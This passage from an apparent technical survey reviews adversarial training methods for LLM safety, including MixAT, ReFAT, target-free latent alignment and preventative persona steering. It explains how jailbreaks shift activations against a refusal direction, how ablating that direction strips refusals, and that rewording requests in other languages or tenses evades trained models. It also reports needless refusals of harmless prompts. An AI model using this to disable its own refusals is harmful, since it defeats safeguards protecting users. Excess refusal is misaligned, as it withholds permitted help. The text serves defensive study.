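MixAT rewords a harmful request and then perturbs the embeddings of the new wording, so training covers regions around several versions of the request. It was the most robust method in the comparison, but the model trained with it refused 60% of the harmless XSTest requests and had the lowest MT-Bench score. The robustness test used only 40 harmful requests, so each one changes the result by 2.5 percentage points. The researchers could not reproduce the published LAT model's robustness with LAT's own code.

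Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point to a different weakness in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. An adversarially trained model may resist an elaborate attack but answer the same harmful request in another language or in the past tense. Embedding perturbations cover only the neighbourhood of each training prompt, so a small set of prompts leaves most of the language uncovered. This resembles the failure on unseen domains, since translating a request changes its form far more than a small ε allows.

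Their remedy uses a diffusion language model, which can generate a prompt to fit a given reply. For each harmful reply they generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 most effective and ran CAT on those. They report considerably better robustness than with earlier methods.

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims instead to vary the harmful behaviour. LAT computes one perturbation per step, so it produces one kind of harmful answer. Chen and colleagues' method learns several perturbations of an early layer at once and measures the average shift each causes in a later layer. It maximises the nuclear norm of these shifts, which is the sum of the singular values of the matrix whose columns are the shifts. Two shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 2 if they are perpendicular but √2 (about 1.41) if they are identical, so the method favours perturbations with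 different effects. Chen and colleagues report more varied harmful answers during training and better resistance to jailbreaks afterwards.

### Removing the refusal direction

The methods so far search for a new perturbation of each prompt. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, used a direction that they could compute from averages. Arditi and colleagues had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. At each layer, this refusal feature is

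r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests.

To remove the direction r from an activation h, the program subtracts the part of h that lies along r. If r = (3, 4), the unit vector along r is (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (5, 10) extends 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11 units along r, so the program subtracts 11 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.6, 8.8) and leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which is perpendicular to r.

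Yu and colleagues found that four kinds of jailbreak all shifted activations in roughly the opposite direction to the refusal feature. When they restored the feature to its usual value during these attacks, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone because it shows that the attacks depended on this shift.

They also tested whether the refusal feature approximates the worst possible perturbation by ranking it against 99 random directions of the same length. Features from the last few layers ranked near the top. This is a weak test, since random directions rarely do much harm. A comparison with PGD would have been more informative.

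Their training method, ReFAT, removes the refusal feature from some of the harmful prompts and trains the model to refuse them anyway. It leaves harmless prompts alone and trains the model to answer them. Every four updates, it recomputes the feature from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because training changes the activations. The finished model runs without any removal. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B, with the share of successful attacks in the middle three columns:

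| Training | MMLU | Optimised extra text | Reworded requests | Refusal feature removed | Passes per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 0 |
| Refusal training | 65.0% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 2 |
| CAT | 65.0% | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 22 |
| LAT | 63.8% | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 22 |
| ReFAT | 65.2% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 2.5 |

ReFAT's largest advantage is against the attack it trains on. It performs comparably to CAT and LAT against the other two attacks, while using about a ninth of the passes. It still failed on some prompts that led the model to answer in another language or in slang, perhaps because Yu and colleagues computed the feature from requests in ordinary English.

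The effect on needless refusals is hard to judge. Yu and colleagues found that the ReFAT model answered 97.6% of XSTest requests and the published LAT model 98.0%. In *MixAT*, the published LAT model answered only 63.6%. The two studies used different subsets of XSTest and different graders, so their figures are not directly comparable.

Two successors to ReFAT change how training removes the refusal direction. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) removes it at random and finds that removing it too rarely gives too little protection, while removing it too often causes needless refusals. In its experiments, using one fixed direction worked better than recomputing it during training, as ReFAT does. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) disables every refusal direction found so far and trains the model to refuse without them, so it must learn a new one. Chen and colleagues object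 that removing a single refusal direction tends to produce direct compliance and so does not prepare a model for more varied harmful behaviour.

### Adding a persona vector

Preventative steering adds a direction to a model's activations during training so that the model does not learn it. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2025 to stop fine-tuning, or further training on new data, from giving a model unwanted traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The directions they add are called persona vectors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a persona vector as the difference between the average activations of two groups, one with the trait and one without, at the layer where adding it has the strongest effect.

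Suppose that fitting the new data requires a trait score of 2 and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the score reaches 2. If a vector added during training raises the score by 1.5, the weights need to raise it by only 0.5, so the score is 0.5 when the vector is removed.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this on three models with training data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts). Fine-tuning without steering raised the trait score from between 4% and 34% to between 89% and 100%. The table shows the scores after fine-tuning with the strongest steering, and how often attacks succeeded on the models trained to hallucinate:

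| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Attack success without steering | Attack success with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Steering only partly reduced the traits, and on Llama it hardly affected hallucination. MMLU changed by at most 2.1 points in each series of tests, which supports the original argument that the method preserves general ability. But the hallucination vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the hallucination data had weakened refusals and that steering partly prevented this. The sycophancy vector changed refusals only slightly, and the direction of the change differed between safety tests.

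Each result comes from a single run. Tang and colleagues also did not test a random vector of the same length, so it is unclear how much of the effect on refusals depends on the vector's direction.

### Comparison with the domain gradient

The studies above do not establish the resemblance between these methods and CrossGrad, which is an interpretation. A difference between two averages is closely related to a classifier's gradient. If every feature has the same variance and the features are uncorrelated, the best linear classifier for two normally distributed groups has weights proportional to that difference. The gradient of this classifier's score is the same for every input, so one direction can be used for all prompts. CrossGrad's domain classifier is a deep network whose gradient differs from image to image.

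| Method | Source of the direction | Change during training | What the network should learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossGrad | Gradient of the domain loss | Adds it to the image | To recognise the letter in any font |
| ReFAT | Harmful minus harmless requests | Removes it from activations | To refuse without relying on this direction |
| Preventative steering | Responses with the trait minus those without | Adds it to activations | To fit the data without acquiring the trait |

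CrossGrad changes the font, which should not affect the label. In ReFAT, the two groups are harmful and harmless requests, and the correct response depends on that difference. This is like the case where every A is italic and every B is upright, in which CrossGrad reduces to adversarial training. ReFAT is therefore closer to adversarial training than to CrossGrad, but it uses an average direction instead of searching for a perturbation.

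Preventative steering has the opposite aim from CrossGrad and ReFAT. Those methods make a feature less reliable during training so that the network has to use others, whereas preventative steering supplies the feature so that the weights do not have to produce it. It also depends on adding the same persona vector to every example. If the program added the vector to a random half of the examples, the weights would still have to produce the trait for the other half.
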